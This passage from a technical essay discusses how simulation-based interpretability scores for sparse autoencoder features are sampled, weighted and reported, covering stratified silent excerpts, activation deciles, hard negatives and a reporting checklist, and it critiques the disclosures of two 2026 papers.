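The sampling rule would also need to change for rare features, because it mainly selects hits. With a firing rate of 0.1 per cent, a hit contributes 999 times as much to the product as a false alarm. At the earlier rates of 0.9 and 0.01, even a guide that matched every prediction exactly would put 98 per cent of the draws on hits and about 1 per cent on false alarms, roughly the same share of false alarms as in uniform sampling. Yet false alarms determine how much the predictions vary, and therefore the denominator of the correlation.

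One solution is to put the silent excerpts on which the low-compute simulator predicts activity in a separate stratum. Suppose these make up 2 per cent of silent excerpts but contain 80 per cent of the false alarms. If tokens are independent, taking 25 of the 50 silent excerpts from this stratum would reduce the variance of the estimated false-alarm rate by more than half, as much as simulating about 2.4 times as many silent excerpts without stratifying. The gain is limited because the few false alarms outside the stratum still have large weights.

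Combining repeated answers from a simulator would probably help less than it does with people. The Bayesian method assumes that raters make independent errors, but a simulator that mistakes "judge" for "lawyer" once will probably do it again. A simulation score also rates an explanation as used by a particular simulator, so the simulator's errors are part of what the score measures.

### Sampling across the activation range

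Strata can also show where an explanation fails. To compare ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues scored each of more than 500 features on 100 non-activating contexts and 100 activating ones, ten from each decile of the feature's activation distribution. They used these samples for detection, fuzzing and a method based on text embeddings, but the same design would work for simulation.

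Deciles contain equal numbers of activations, whereas Anthropic's 2023 intervals covered equal ranges of strength. Sampling equally from the deciles therefore keeps weak and strong activations in their natural proportions. A hit rate averaged over the deciles needs no weighting, and the rates for individual deciles show whether the explanation works only for strong activations.

Activating contexts are still far more common in the sample than in ordinary text. Suppose a language model recognises 90 of the 100 activating contexts and wrongly flags five of the 100 non-activating ones. Its answers correlate at 0.85 with the truth in this sample. If only 0.01 per cent of ordinary contexts activate the feature, the upper limit that Paulo and colleagues give, the weighted correlation is 0.04. Even if the model wrongly flagged none of the 100 non-activating contexts, its true false-positive rate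 could be as high as 3 per cent, and at that rate only about one in 330 of its positive answers would be correct. The sample is large enough to compare explanations across activation strengths, but too small to estimate precision in ordinary text.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a test that focuses more on activation strength. In each question, a language model reads an explanation and ranks three examples, one each from the feature's low, medium and high activations. The score is the share of questions with a perfect ranking, so guessing gives about 17 per cent. On 80 synthetic features, this test always scored the correct explanation above one that swapped the medium and high activations. Predicting activations on a fixed scale scored the correct explanation higher for 67 features, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. A balanced sample can therefore expose errors about strength,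 but its score doesn't measure how often the explanation would lead to false positives in ordinary text.

### Counterexamples from similar features

Hard negatives are texts that resemble a feature's activating text but don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues list the choice of non-activating examples among the parts of scoring that need refinement. EleutherAI had earlier tried using text that activates features with similar decoder directions.

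*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* supports the idea that such neighbours have related meanings. Features with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. In one pair from an SAE for Pythia-160M, the first feature fires on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. The second feature's other 50 firings would be good hard negatives for the first, because an explanation such as "determiners" would wrongly predict activity there.

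Text from a neighbouring feature is not always a counterexample. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that, among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5 per cent fire mostly in different places, while in 15.3 per cent one feature fires mostly where the other also fires. A researcher must therefore check the original feature's activation on every token.

Hard negatives still need weights. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a researcher could search a corpus for 50 excerpts with an activating "stop", 50 with an ordinary "stop" and 50 without the word. Without weights, the explanation "the word stop" would score 0.71, because the feature fires on half of the words where the explanation predicts it will. Ordinary uses were nine times as common as activating ones in the earlier example, so they should get nine times the weight. This lowers the score to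 0.32, the value for a very large random sample. The researcher needs only 150 excerpts, whereas more than 1,700 random ones would have contained only ten ordinary uses. The weights are easy to set here because a program can count the word "stop". For "legal terminology", the researcher would first have to estimate how common the near misses are.

The choice of sample should depend on the question:

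| Sample | Question it answers | What an ordinary-text score would need |
|---|---|---|
| Top-only | Can the simulator find the active tokens in the strongest excerpts? | Excerpts from the rest of the text |
| Activation deciles with silent text | Does the explanation work for weak activations as well as strong ones? | Weights and many more silent excerpts |
| Hard negatives | Does the explanation rule out similar text? | The frequency of that text, plus active and random text |
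| Random-only | How well do the predictions match activations in ordinary text? | Enough excerpts for hits and false alarms |

### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist for automated interpretability scores. It covers several methods, so it leaves out some details that simulation scores depend on.

| Item | In the checklist? | What to report for a simulation score |
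|---|---|---|
| Text collection | Yes | Name, size and kind of text |
| Active excerpts | Yes | Number, length and ranking rule |
| Other excerpts | No | Number, and whether the feature had to fire in them |
| Separate scores | No | Top-only and random-only scores side by side, next to any pooled score |
| Firing rate | No | Rate in ordinary text and in the sample |
| Silent samples | No | How many there were, and whether they were dropped, redrawn or scored as zero |
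| Draws | Yes | Number of independent draws and the spread of scores |
| Explainer | Yes | Model and version |
| Simulator | No | Model, version and whether it predicts all tokens at once |
| Stability | Yes | Intraclass correlation or overlap between top-ranked features |

A researcher who weights the sample should also report the weights and how many false alarms the estimate is based on. A score of 0.65 based on three false alarms is much less certain than the same score based on 300.

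To test stability, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws. A method passes if its intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap between lists of top-scoring features is at least twice that expected by chance. The second threshold is very low. With 239 features, two lists of ten share an average of 0.4 features by chance, so a method could pass with an average of less than one shared feature. Anyone who wants to select individual features for closer study needs a much stricter standard.

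### What two 2026 papers disclose

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation scores to improve explanations of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. It splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and writes an explanation for each. It then revises each explanation up to five times, generating eight candidates per round and keeping the one with the highest score. Across three language models, average scores rose from 0.33–0.60 to 0.39–0.66.

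The paper names the text collections, the layers and the fine-tuned simulator's base model. It describes the scoring text only as held-out examples, without giving the number of excerpts, their length, the mix of top and random text, or the number of draws. Liu and colleagues built their corpus from text that strongly activates the neurons, so the scores may be closer to top-only scores than to random-only ones. They also chose the 200 neurons per layer that activate most often, but did not report how often these activate. Samples with no activations are unlikely to be a problem for such neurons, but the results may not apply to neurons that activate less often.

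The paper also does not describe a separate set of text for the final scores. If the same held-out text was used to choose candidates and to score the winner, selection could explain part of the improvement of 0.05 to 0.10. For example, if forty equally good candidates had scores that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best score would be about 0.09 above their average.

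*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes simulation scoring but uses its own ranking test for its main results. It warns that a uniform sample may contain no text that activates a rare feature. An explanation could then appear perfectly accurate if the language model always predicted zero activation. The main text also criticises scales based on a feature's maximum activation, but doesn't discuss the mix of top-activating and random text in OpenAI's protocol.

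The paper describes its own sample more explicitly, with one example from each activation group in every question. It repeats its main comparison on features matched by firing frequency, and tests two explainers with two judges on six SAEs. Its main result is that the features contributing most to an SAE's total activation have less accurate explanations, and this held on average in these checks. Accuracy was 61.8 per cent for those features and 64.1 per cent for the rest, but these figures are for the balanced questions and are not weighted to ordinary text.
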